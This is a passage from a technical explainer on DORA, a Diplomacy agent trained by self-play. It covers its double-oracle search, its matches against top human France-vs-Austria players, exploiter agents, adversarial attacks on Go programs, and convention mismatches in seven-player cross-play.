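½ [*V*(*s*; *w*) − *r*(*s*) − γ Σ σ(*a*) *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*); *w*′)]².

The first term is the network's current estimate for the position, and the rest is the same target as in the update rule. When the network scores several players, the loss adds up the squared differences for each player. The target uses *w*′, a slightly older copy of the settings, which the agent replaces only occasionally. If the target used the newest settings, each adjustment to the network would also move the target.

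In the example, an estimate of 0.60 for France against a target of 0.486 contributes ½ × 0.114², or about 0.0065, to the loss.

The policy loss is

−Σ σᵢ(*a*ᵢ) log πᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ; *u*),

where σᵢ(*a*ᵢ) is the equilibrium probability of action *a*ᵢ for player *i*, and πᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ; *u*) is the probability that the policy network gives it. The sum runs over all players and all their actions. This quantity, called *cross-entropy*, is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the policy network gives 80% to striking west, 10% to striking east and 10% to other actions. France's part of the loss is then −(4/7 log 0.8 + 3/7 log 0.1), or 1.11. If the network gave 4/7 and 3/7 to the two attacks, the loss would fall to 0.68, the minimum.

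Over many games, the policy network thus learns to propose the actions that equilibria use. Its proposals need to include the useful actions, but not in exactly the right proportions, since regret matching calculates a new mixture every turn.

DORA's networks receive the same information as SearchBot's network, including the previous position and recent orders, but process it with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer lets information pass between any two places on the map and learns which connections matter, whereas DipNet's design fixed in advance which places are adjacent. The policy and value networks are separate. Combining them would not save computation, because the agent needs the policy network only for the current position and the value network only for positions one turn later. In the two-player version, the two networks have 24.8 million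 parameters in total.

### Random moves during self-play

If both players always followed their equilibrium mixtures, training games would soon look alike, and the value network would learn little about other positions. DORA therefore sometimes replaces a player's action with a random one from the policy network's candidates. It is most likely to do this at the start of the game, because games would otherwise begin similarly.

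| | Two-player game | Seven-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1901 | 80% | 30% |
| Fall 1901 | 50% | 20% |
| Later turns | 10% | 10% |

DORA can choose a random opening move four times out of five during training because its value target doesn't depend on the action played. If France's expected score at the equilibrium is 0.486, the target for the position is 0.486 even when France then makes a random move and loses. The random move only determines which position the agent learns about next. This much randomness would ruin many other training methods, because the result of the game would be a poor measure of how good the opening position is for a player who moves well.

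However, this exploration cannot solve the problem in Tyrolia, because the random actions also come only from the moves that the policy network proposes.

### The double-oracle step

To find actions outside the policy network's proposals, DORA generates a pool of new actions by altering good ones. The altered actions are *local modifications*, because each differs from an existing action only in one part of the map. For each player in turn, the step works as follows:

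1. Pick one of the player's likeliest actions in the current equilibrium.
2. Pick a random location on the map and find the player's units next to it.
3. Give those units new random legal orders that fit together, and leave the player's other orders as they were.
4. Repeat this until the pool contains 1,000 actions.
5. Estimate the expected score of each action in the pool against the other players' equilibrium mixtures.
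6. If the best one beats the player's current expected score by more than 0.04, add it to the list and solve the stage game again.

After going through all the players, DORA starts another round, up to six in total. It stops earlier if a whole round adds nothing.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for choosing actions this way. Changing a good action slightly is far more likely to produce another good action than drawing at random from all legal actions. Nearby units are also more likely to need new orders together than units at opposite ends of the map.

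In the Austrian position, if the random location is Tyrolia, the neighboring units in Munich, Venice, Vienna and Trieste get new orders, and the units in Budapest and Sevastopol keep theirs. The four units have 17 × 8 × 18 × 18 = 44,064 combinations of orders, about 1% of the full total. If the random location is Bohemia, only the units in Munich and Vienna get new orders, which leaves 306 combinations. If the other units already have the right orders, the action Austria needs is one of those 306.

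The step can change the value of a position considerably. In the example with two centers, suppose Austria has a third action, missing from its list, that holds France to 0.3 whichever center France strikes. Austria's expected score at the old equilibrium is 0.514, and the new action would raise it to 0.7. The gain of 0.186 is well above 0.04, so DORA adds the action. France's expected score in the new equilibrium is only 0.3, and the value network learns this figure instead of 0.486. When Bakhtin and colleagues added Austria's best action to the list in the real game, France's expected score also fell, as did the probability of the move from Marseilles to Piedmont.

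The fully trained DORA finds the Austrian action in this position without the double-oracle step, because its policy network has learned to propose it.

An action can also enter the list only because the value network overrates the position it leads to, but training tends to correct such errors. If the overrated action becomes part of the equilibrium, the agent often plays it, reaches the overrated position and recalculates that position's value from the positions that follow.

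Even with the correction, local modification can miss the best action. During training, DORA makes a player's pool only once per turn, so it cannot alter an action, add it to the list and then alter it again on the same turn. If the best action differs from the listed ones in two distant parts of the map, the agent can reach it only in stages, and one of the two changes must first be worthwhile on its own so that the policy network learns it and proposes it in later games. If neither change helps without the other, local modification may never find the action.

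### What the search costs

Most of the computing time goes into value estimates, and each estimate takes one run of the value network on one position. In the two-player game, a stage game with 50 candidates per player has 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations. The agent stores each estimate and reuses it whenever regret matching returns to the same combination, so it needs at most 2,500 estimates, however many iterations it runs.

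Searching for a best response among 1,000 actions against 50 opposing ones would take 50,000 estimates, 20 times as many as computing the equilibrium. DORA therefore keeps only the opponent's eight most likely actions and scales up their probabilities to sum to 1, which reduces the number of estimates to 8,000. The error is small when the opponent's other actions have little probability, which is common because equilibria often put most of their probability on a few actions.

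The difference in computation also explains why DORA handles the players one at a time. After it adds an action for France, solving the stage game again takes at most 50 new estimates, one for each Austrian candidate. This small amount of computation lets the search for an Austrian action take the new French one into account.

By comparison, an exact search of Austria's actions in the Tyrolia position would need about 34 million estimates, even against only eight French actions.

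DORA can also use the double-oracle step when it plays a real game. It then has more time per turn and searches more thoroughly.

| Setting | Training | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the pool | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Opponent's actions kept | 8 | 20 |
| Gain an action needs to join the list | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 6 | 16 |
| New pool in each round | No | Yes |

A single search during play can take 200,000 estimates. Because each round starts with a new pool, the agent can alter an action it added in an earlier round, and so build larger changes step by step.

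With seven players, even the stage game has too many combinations of actions to evaluate in full, so DORA estimates expected scores by sampling the other players' actions. It also limits each player to six candidate actions per unit, so a player with three units gets 18 instead of 50.

### Pretraining and hardware

An untrained policy network is a poor source of candidate actions. It may strongly favor an arbitrary few rather than treat all actions equally, and the double-oracle step would then have to rediscover the others. An untrained value network is just as unhelpful, because the agent would learn from its own meaningless estimates until correct values had propagated back from the end of the game.

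Bakhtin and colleagues solve both problems with a short pretraining phase, which uses self-play like the rest of training. The agent draws each player's 50 candidates at random from all legal actions, solves the stage game over them and trains the policy network on the result. The policy network learns to spread its probability widely, with slightly more on better actions. The value network learns to predict the final result of the game directly, so it produces rough but meaningful values much sooner.

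The main run for the two-player game used 192 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs) in 24 machines and took about a week, or roughly 32,000 GPU-hours. Four GPUs trained the networks and the rest played games, with up to eight games on each GPU, or about 1,500 at a time. Even so, the speed of playing games limited the speed of training. Training drew batches of 1,024 positions from a store of 1,280,000, and the system slowed training whenever it would have used each new position more than about six times on average, to keep the networks from overfitting to a small set of games.

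Learning the full seven-player game takes much more computation than learning the two-player version. Each game lasts four to five times as long, and each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations, so computing the equilibria for one game takes 12 to 15 times as much work. The computation for the double-oracle step grows even more, because with seven players, at least one is more likely to find a better action and trigger another round. Bakhtin and colleagues used smaller networks for the seven-player version and turned on the double-oracle step only after an initial period of training.

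### What is proved about convergence

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games where the players' actions fully determine the next position, the values computed by an exact version of Nash value iteration converge to those of a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. This version keeps a separate value for every position in a table and solves each stage game over all legal actions. Once the values have converged, a player who follows an equilibrium of each stage game plays optimally.

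The proof works by showing that the method is Nash Q-learning in another form. The *Q* value of a combination of actions is the reward and value of the position it leads to, so updating the value of one position has the same effect as updating the *Q* values of all the combinations that lead there. Hu and Wellman had already proved that Nash Q-learning converges under certain conditions. The exact version of the method meets those conditions in two-player zero-sum games, but DORA itself does not.

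| The proof requires | DORA uses |
|---|---|
| A separate value for every position | A network, in which adjusting one position's value also changes others |
| An exact equilibrium over all legal actions | 256 iterations of regret matching over a short list |
| Unlimited visits to every position | Random moves from the list only, so some positions may never occur |
| A learning rate that shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity | A fixed base learning rate of 0.0001 |

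The short list is the most serious of these departures, because the best action may not be on it, as in Tyrolia. The double-oracle step makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. The other departures matter less. Regret matching gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game if it runs long enough, although halving the error can take four times as many iterations. Fixed learning rates are common in deep learning and usually work well.

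With seven players, even the exact version has no guarantee. The proof requires every stage game to have an *adversarial equilibrium*, in which no player does worse if any of the others change their strategies, even together. Two-player zero-sum games always have one. In the majority-voting game from the first section, "everyone picks 0" is an equilibrium but not an adversarial one, because if two players switch to 1 together, the third loses a point.

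Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that having several equilibria can be a problem in practice. They tested Nash Q-learning on two small games in which two players move around a grid, neither of which met the conditions of the proof. The method always converged in the first game, which had a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value.

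### Comparison with AlphaZero

DORA broadly resembles AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Like DORA, AlphaZero starts from random play, uses a search to choose better moves than its network would alone, and trains the network to predict the outcome of the search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Both systems use most of their hardware to play games. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to play and 64 newer ones to train.

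| | AlphaZero | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Options per turn | 4,672 possible moves in its encoding of chess | Often more than 10²⁰ actions |
| Search | Many moves ahead, with 800 simulations per move in training | One turn ahead, with regret matching |
| Target for the value estimate | The final result of the game | The equilibrium value of the current turn |
| Role of the policy estimate | Guides the whole search | Supplies the candidates |
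| Source of unfamiliar moves | Random noise in the move probabilities | Random candidates and the double-oracle step |

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which assumes that players take turns. In the two-center example, this gives the wrong value because France and Austria move at once. If the search has France move first, Austria can reply to the attack it sees, so France gets at most 0.4. If Austria moves first, France can strike the uncovered center and get at least 0.6. The correct value is 0.486. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues call Monte Carlo tree search unsound for games with simultaneous actions, and DORA uses regret matching instead.

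AlphaZero trains its value estimate on the actual result of the game. Its loss includes the term (*z* − *v*)², where *v* is the predicted result and *z* is the actual one (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). The actual result contains no estimation error, but it depends on everything that happened later in the game, including mistakes and random moves. DORA instead computes its target from the value network's estimates for the next turn. This avoids the dependence on later play and so allows a high rate of random opening moves, but any errors in those estimates carry over into the target.

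The policy estimate also has less influence in DORA than in AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search explores a move more when the network gives it a high probability, so a move with a low one is explored much only if it gets good results. In DORA, the probabilities only affect which actions go on the list. After that, regret matching treats an action with a probability of 40% the same as one with 0.1%.

AlphaZero doesn't need a double-oracle step, because its network can give each legal move its own probability, and the added noise gives even unlikely moves a chance. For games with too many actions to list, the closest relative of DORA's method is a single-agent technique. *Q-Learning in enormous action spaces via amortized approximate maximization* (Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to propose actions and another to estimate their *Q* values. On each step, the agent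 compares a sample of proposed actions with a sample of completely random ones, and the first network learns to propose the best action found. The agent learned effective policies in a simulated 3D world with more than 3,500 actions.

When only one player has a choice to make, the equilibrium of a stage game is that player's best action, and deep Nash value iteration reduces to the technique of Van de Wiele and colleagues. The two methods still differ in how they keep finding new actions. Van de Wiele and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the proposal network for spreading probability across actions, so that it does not settle on one too early. DORA's policy loss has no such term, so it relies on the double-oracle step and the mixed strategies in its equilibria to keep the proposals varied.

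Later work on single agents supports the use of learned proposals. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) tested two versions of an agent that could compare only two actions at a time. One version drew both actions at random, while the second drew one at random and took the other from a trained network. The version with the network learned better, and its advantage was greatest on tasks with more complex actions, which involved setting up to six quantities at once. A Diplomacy player with 17 units must choose 17 orders, so purely random proposals should do even worse there.

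## DORA in the two-player game, France against Austria

If DORA did badly in a seven-player game, it might have failed to find good actions among more than 10²⁰, or it might have played well by conventions that the other players didn't share. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore first tested it on France vs. Austria (FvA), a two-player version of Diplomacy in which only the first problem remains.

### One opponent on the full map

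One player starts with France's three units and the other with Austria's. webDiplomacy's *What is 1v1 Diplomacy?* (2018) explains that the home centers of the other five powers are neutral, so either player can capture Warsaw just as they would Sweden. The map, the rules for orders and the 18-center requirement for winning are the same as in the full game.

The two players compete for 28 neutral centers, so both soon have many units, and the number of possible actions grows as large as it does with seven players. But there is no third player to support or betray. FvA is a two-player zero-sum game, so an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each side equally often will not lose on average to any opponent.

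Human players still have habits in FvA, and knowing them can help. webDiplomacy gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of Austrian players choose the same opening, and France can answer with one opening that wins 45% of games against it or another that wins 60%. The second is better unless the first wins at least 35 percentage points more often against the other 30% of Austrians. An equilibrium player gives up these extra wins but is safe without knowing the habits, because it has no ally whose orders must match its own.

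Austria has an advantage over France. A user in the webDiplomacy forum thread *France vs Austria Bot Challenge* reported that Austria won 53.7% of about 19,400 games and France won 39.7%, with the rest drawn. Another user explained that France has to win on three fronts, around Tunis, in Germany and in Scandinavia, while Austria has many ways to win. Bakhtin and colleagues often saw France win only about a third of games between agents of similar strength. In a fair test, each player therefore plays both sides equally often, so that players of equal strength average 50%.

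### The matches against top players

Bakhtin and colleagues invited leading FvA players on webDiplomacy to play ten games each against DORA, at their own pace and with any number of practice games beforehand. Five players took part, ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th in the site's Ghost-Rating for FvA. Allowing practice made the test harder for DORA, because the players could look for its weaknesses in advance, while DORA did not learn from the games.

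The five players completed 26 games that counted. The table gives DORA's average scores with one standard error, which measures how much an average would typically vary if the matches were repeated.

| | As Austria | As France | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Raw score | 100% | 73% ± 12 | 87% ± 6 |
| Score after variance reduction | 89% ± 5 | 66% ± 7 | 78% ± 4 |

DORA won every game as Austria and well over half of the points as France, the harder side.

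### Taking luck out of the scores

The lower set of scores corrects for luck in DORA's own random choices. DORA draws each action from a mixture, and some draws turn out better than others against what the opponent did. Since DORA records its mixture every turn, the researchers can estimate how lucky each draw was and subtract that estimate from the score.

The example with two centers from the previous section shows how. DORA plays France and strikes west with probability 4/7 and east with probability 3/7. Austria covers east. According to the value network, France's expected final score is now 0.7 if it struck west and 0.2 if it struck east. Before the draw, DORA could expect

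4/7 × 0.7 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 0.486

against this defense. If the draw was west, DORA was lucky by 0.7 − 0.486 = 0.214. If it was east, DORA was unlucky by 0.286. Suppose there was no other luck in the game. A win after striking west then counts as 0.786 instead of 1, and a loss after striking east counts as 0.286 instead of 0.

In general, let *a*ₜ be DORA's action on turn *t*, *b*ₜ the opponent's, σₜ DORA's mixture and *Q* the estimated final score. The luck on that turn is

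δₜ = *Q*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ) − Σ σₜ(*a*) *Q*(*a*, *b*ₜ),

and the corrected result of the game is *R* − (δ₁ + δ₂ + …), where *R* is the actual result.

The correction doesn't favor either player. Both players choose at the same time, so the opponent's action can't depend on DORA's draw, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. In the example, 4/7 × 0.214 equals 3/7 × 0.286. This holds even if the value network's estimates are wrong, although bad estimates would remove less of the variation. In informal test games, the correction cut the variance roughly in half, which has the same effect as playing twice as many games. Bakhtin and colleagues committed to using it before they assembled the results against humans, so they did not choose it for its effect on the score. It lowered the score by 9 points, which suggests that DORA had been lucky in its draws.

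### How much 26 games can show

The corrected average of 78% is seven standard errors above 50%, so DORA's lead over the group is very unlikely to be luck. The results for each side are less precise. As France, DORA's corrected score is a little over two standard errors above 50%, but a player only as strong as its opponents should score well below 50% on that side.

DORA's 13 straight wins as Austria suggest that it was stronger than its opponents, but they don't show that it is nearly unbeatable on that side. If DORA had been no stronger than its opponents and had won two-thirds of its games as Austria, it would have won 13 in a row about once in 195 attempts. An agent that wins 80% of such games would do so about once in 18 attempts.

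The standard errors also treat the games as independent, but only five people played them. None of the five beat DORA overall, but they averaged about five games each, too few to estimate any one player's chance of winning. The matches are strong evidence that DORA was better than these top players as a group, but weaker evidence that it was better than the best of them.

Public games on webDiplomacy are a much larger but less controlled record. When the Facebook team put an early FvA bot on the site in November 2020, they described it as possibly superhuman and invited users to look for weaknesses (*France vs Austria Bot Challenge*). Experienced players soon listed clear mistakes, such as leaving Burgundy undefended. In the *Fairbot Belt challenge* (2020), another thread on the site, the bot won seven games against people, lost five and drew one.

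The team kept improving the bot, and users in the thread *Fairbot vs FB* later put its record at more than 5,000 games, with 80% won and 12% drawn. One needed over 50 attempts to beat it for the first time. These figures combine several versions of the bot and opponents of every level, so they can't replace the results of the 26 games, but they do show that people occasionally beat it.

DORA's strength also depends on using the right model and settings. In the thread *Austria vs Bots* (2023), webDiplomacy's developer described reinstalling what looked like the DORA model. A user counted only 15 wins and 20 losses for the new bot and asked whether DORA could be that bad. The developer then matched the setup to the published one, and the same user recognized the old, much stronger opponent within a few turns.

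### Which parts of the training mattered

To see how much the double-oracle step contributed, Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents with different versions of it and rated them on the Elo scale. On this scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

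| Double-oracle step in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 927 ± 13 |
| Pool of random legal actions | 956 ± 13 |
| Pool of local modifications | 1023 ± 13 |

The agent trained with local modifications should score about 63% against the one trained without a double-oracle step. Random pools helped much less, and their 29-point lead is small enough to be chance. This fits the Tyrolia example, in which a random pool of 1,000 actions would almost never contain either of Austria's two good replies.

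The type of network made an even larger difference.

| Network | Elo rating | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, as in SearchBot | 898 ± 13 | 46.8 million |
| Small transformer | 1041 ± 7 | 9.3 million |
| Larger transformer | 1061 ± 12 | 12.4 million |
| Larger transformer, with separate policy and value networks | 1123 ± 13 | 24.8 million |

The small transformer beat the graph network by 143 points with a fifth of the parameters. Splitting the policy and value networks added another 62 points but also doubled the parameter count, so some of that gain may come from size alone. The final version's expected score against the graph network is 79%.

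All these ratings come from 100 games against each of several of the team's own agents, so they don't measure strength against people. The standard errors reflect chance in those games, but not any variation between training runs of the same agent.

Bakhtin and colleagues separately tested the double-oracle step during play. Two copies of the same agent played each other, and only one of them searched for new actions. The table gives the searching copy's average score for three agents from different stages of the project, with standard errors of about 2 points.

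| Search during play | Agent whose policy network did not learn | Agent with a graph network | Agent with a small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random legal actions | 75% | 48% | 47% |
| Local modifications | 89% | 59% | 56% |

The search helps most when the agent's proposals are poor. In the first agent, the value network was trained but the policy network was fixed, so even random search often found better actions than those the agent proposed. The two later agents had learned to propose most of the useful actions. Random search no longer helped them, but local modifications still found some actions they had missed.

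### Training an agent to beat DORA

To estimate DORA's exploitability, Bakhtin and colleagues froze the agent and trained exploiters to beat it.

They tried two methods. The first was the actor-critic method that Gray and colleagues had used against a fast copy of SearchBot, but this time the exploiter trained against the real agent, including its search. The method treats the opponent as an unknown part of the environment and learns only from the results of its own actions.

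The second method trains an exploiter that starts as a copy of DORA's networks and continues DORA's training with one change. On every turn, the exploiter first computes the frozen DORA's mixture, then runs regret matching for itself alone with that mixture held fixed, so it learns a best response instead of an equilibrium. Its value network learns which positions DORA will later handle badly, and its policy network learns to propose actions that take advantage of this. A third test trained only the value network.

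| Exploiter | Score against DORA | Score against DORA with double oracle during play |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 77.0% | – |
| Adapted DORA training, value network only | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Adapted DORA training, both networks | 90.5% | 85.8% |

The strongest exploiter won 90.5% of its games against DORA, while the five top humans together took 13% of the points against it, or 22% after variance reduction. Because equal players average 50%, DORA's exploitability is at least about 40 percentage points out of a possible 50.

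Much of the exploiter's success came from learning to propose new actions, which raised its score from 65.7% to 90.5%. DORA accounts only for the opposing actions on its own list, so it is probably vulnerable to good actions missing from that list. Searching for more actions during play reduces the exploiter's score, but by less than 5 points.

### Why top players could not do the same

Unlike a human, the exploiter can compute DORA's mixture in any position, though not the action DORA will draw from it. A person sees only one action per turn and rarely meets the same position twice after the opening, so they have little chance to work out the probabilities by counting. The exploiter can also play far more practice games than any person.

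The exploiter's task is also easier than DORA's. It only has to find an action that does well against a known mixture, while DORA has to get its probabilities right because it doesn't know its opponent. In the guessing game from the first section, a player could profit from an opponent's wrong proportions by always making the same move. This would work badly against an opponent who could respond, but a frozen opponent can't. In a long game of Diplomacy, an exploiter can gain from many small errors of this kind.

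The Facebook team and the players had discussed this issue in the early days of the public bot, in *France vs Austria Bot Challenge* (2020). An experienced player argued that a person doesn't need to calculate an equilibrium to draw on average with a bot that plays one. Any action that the equilibrium uses will do, just as always playing rock draws on average against a random rock-paper-scissors player. One of the bot's developers agreed but said that finding such actions can be very hard in a complicated game. Poker professionals had lost to bots of this kind even though they knew the bots would not adapt. The player suspected that FvA was too simple for this difficulty to protect a bot. The matches with DORA support the developer's view, at least for five strong players with time to practice.

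Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that two players can both be far better than any human and still be very unequal. In Go, some superhuman programs are more than 1,000 Elo points apart, so the stronger one wins nearly every game. A score of 90.5% corresponds to a gap of only about 390 points. DORA's exploiter might therefore be a better FvA player in general or a specialist that would lose to other opponents, and matches against DORA alone can't show which.

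### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Later research on Go made this distinction. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

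The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late. The adversary's success therefore comes from a specific flaw in KataGo, not general skill. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games when it used ten million search steps per move.

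Wang and colleagues also found that human experts could learn the trick and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. DORA's matches against people are therefore less reassuring, since an exploiter may find a flaw that people have overlooked but could easily use once they knew about it. It is unclear whether DORA has a flaw that simple, because its exploiter may need to know DORA's exact mixture every turn.

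Making Go programs robust has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Training on known attacks:** KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after some further training, the adversary won 92% of games against it.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense:** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. A new adversary beat the final program in 81% of games, with less than 5% of the program's training computation.
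- **A different network:** They replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, and ring attacks still beat it.

The second defense resembles the double-oracle method, since it repeatedly finds a strong response and prepares the program for it. It made KataGo reliable against earlier adversaries, but each new adversary found another version of the same attack. To a human, these versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to stop. KataGo had apparently learned to recognize particular examples of the attack instead of the attack in general.

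Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. An agent that always faces an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning may never have to correct a mistake they both make. DORA trained this way, against opponents that shared its networks. Its double-oracle step adds unfamiliar actions, but the same value network evaluates them, so when DORA misjudges a position, both sides misjudge it in the same way.

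## DORA in the seven-player game

In the full game, DORA also needs allies, who may have learned different conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate version for seven players, also without human data, and matched it against agents trained on human games, including SearchBot. Those agents did very badly when the other six players were DORAs, but a single DORA playing with six SearchBots also scored less than an equal share.

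### Changes for seven players

The seven-player version of DORA samples combinations of actions instead of evaluating them all, both to compute its training targets and to run the double-oracle step. On the opening turn, six players have 18 candidate actions each and Russia has 24, which gives about 816 million combinations.

It also has a smaller network, with five transformer layers instead of ten, and its first stage of training omits the double-oracle step. The smaller network probably weakened it only slightly, since in France vs. Austria the five-layer network was 20 Elo points weaker than a ten-layer version of the same design.

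During play, DORA also uses rollouts of two movement turns, as SearchBot does, with its own policy network choosing every player's orders. The rollouts improved its play but were too slow to use in training. They also make DORA's forecasts depend heavily on its network's predictions of the other players' orders. Those predictions are accurate when the other players are copies of DORA, but may be badly wrong against different opponents.

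In the matches, DORA and SearchBot used the same search settings, with at most 50 candidate actions per player and 256 iterations of regret matching. Differences in their scores therefore come from what the agents had learned, not from how much they searched.

### One-against-six results

The table gives sum-of-squares scores for six pairs of agents, with each agent taking a turn as the lone player. HumanDNVI-NPU started from networks trained on human games and was then trained further with a version of DORA's self-play. The last row shows two DORA agents from separate training runs. An equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

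| First agent | Second agent | First agent alone among six of the second | Second agent alone among six of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% ± 2.6 | 0.8% ± 0.4 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% ± 2.2 | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% ± 0.4 | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 | 3.2% ± 0.7 |

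In the first three pairs, one agent does better both when it plays alone against six copies of the other and when the roles are reversed, as we would expect if it were simply stronger. In the last three, neither agent gets an equal share when it plays alone.

DORA's 22.8% among DipNets is modest compared with other agents' scores. SearchBot scores more than twice as much, and a plain imitator that Bakhtin and colleagues trained with the same type of network as DORA scored 23.4% without any search. Against stronger opponents, DORA is clearly better than this imitator, which scored only 2.1% among SearchBots.

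SearchBot's older network does not explain why it did so badly among DORAs. A version of SearchBot with the newer type of network scored 13.9%, about an equal share, among six original SearchBots, but only 0.5% among six DORAs.

### A game with two allies

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play led DORA roughly to an equilibrium, but one very different from the equilibrium people play. The fight over Burgundy from the first section shows how this can happen. France can attack from Paris or Marseilles, and the attack succeeds only if England supports that same move. Suppose that success raises France's and England's expected final scores by 4 percentage points each, at Germany's expense, and that failure changes nothing.

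| | England supports Paris | England supports Marseilles |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks from Paris** | 4 points each | 0 |
| **France attacks from Marseilles** | 0 | 4 points each |

Always choosing Paris and always choosing Marseilles are both equilibria, since a player who switched alone would lose 4 points. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a coin, so the attack works only half the time and each gains 2 points on average.

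Nothing in self-play favors Paris over Marseilles, so chance determines which one the players settle on. Suppose that early in training, France happens to attack from Paris 55% of the time. Supporting Paris then earns England 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 points, and supporting Marseilles earns 1.8, so England learns to support Paris. This makes Paris the better choice for France too, and soon both players always choose it. If France had started by attacking from Paris 45% of the time, they would have settled on Marseilles.

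Now suppose a player who has learned the Marseilles convention joins six who have learned the Paris one. When the newcomer plays France, its attacks never get the right support and it gains nothing, whereas a player who chose between the conventions by coin toss would gain 2 points on average. The other six can still cooperate with each other, so the newcomer falls behind, even though it would do as well as anyone among players who share its convention. A lone Paris player among six Marseilles players falls behind in the same way. Two equally good agents can therefore each score less than an equal share when playing alone against six of the other.

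More computation would not solve this, because both conventions are exact equilibria. The double-oracle step doesn't lead from one to the other either, because it adds an action only when a player would gain by switching alone. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data may arrive at a policy that conflicts with human norms, even with infinite computing power.

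Real games contain many such choices. Allies must decide which unit attacks, which supports, and which region to attack first. With just ten independent two-option choices, two training runs would agree on five on average, and on all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

### Whether DORA was simply undertrained

A lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORA agents. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that DORA had not finished learning a much harder game, since SearchBot should then have profited from six weak opponents, as it did among DipNets. The evidence is not conclusive, because six identical players can hold off a better outsider without much skill.

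The match between the two DORAs is more informative because they were trained by the same method with different random seeds. If one were stronger, it should have scored more than 14.3% among six copies of the other, and if they were equally strong and compatible, both should have scored about 14.3%. They scored 7.5% and 3.2%, both more than six standard errors below 14.3%, so relative strength alone cannot explain the results.

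In this match, even an agent trained the same way as DORA scored only a few percent against six copies of DORA, so SearchBot's 1.1% in the same setting is poor evidence that it plays badly.

Gray and colleagues found that two runs of SearchBot's search were compatible, but those runs shared the same networks. The two DORA agents learned their networks separately, so they could have developed different conventions.

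*Cross-play* is a match between separately trained copies of an agent. Hu, Lerer and colleagues recommend it in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) as an easy test of whether a training method could produce good partners for people. If agents that differ only in their random seeds can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with humans. DORA fails this test, but it did somewhat better among SearchBots than among copies of the other DORA. In Diplomacy, a cross-play score depends on the opponents' strength as well as on compatibility, and six DORAs may be harder opponents than six SearchBots.

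A single pair of runs is a small sample. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) studied agents for the cooperative game Yokai and found that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, which a test with few seeds can miss. They trained eight seeds of each version of their agent, and in one version, three were noticeably weaker than the rest.

Wolski and colleagues also discarded versions that did badly even with their own copies. A low cross-play score among the remaining agents was then more likely to mean failed coordination than incompetence. Diplomacy doesn't allow this check, because seven copies of any agent average a score of 1/7, however well they play.

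Separate runs don't always develop incompatible conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents from five independent self-play runs in each setting. The agents did about as well with agents from other runs as with copies of themselves. Perhaps the road layout determines many of the choices that Diplomacy players have to settle by convention.

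### Evidence that training still mattered

Conventions may not be the whole explanation, because some results suggest that DORA was also undertrained. In one experiment, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent from scratch for 300,000 network updates without the double-oracle step, then for 60,000 more with it. The table compares both stages with the final DORA.

| Agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
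|---|---|---|
| 300,000 updates without double oracle | 13.6% ± 1.8 | 3.5% ± 0.9 |
| The same agent after 60,000 more with double oracle | 21.9% ± 2.2 | 8.0% ± 1.4 |
| DORA, 600,000 updates | 22.8% ± 2.2 | 11.0% ± 1.5 |

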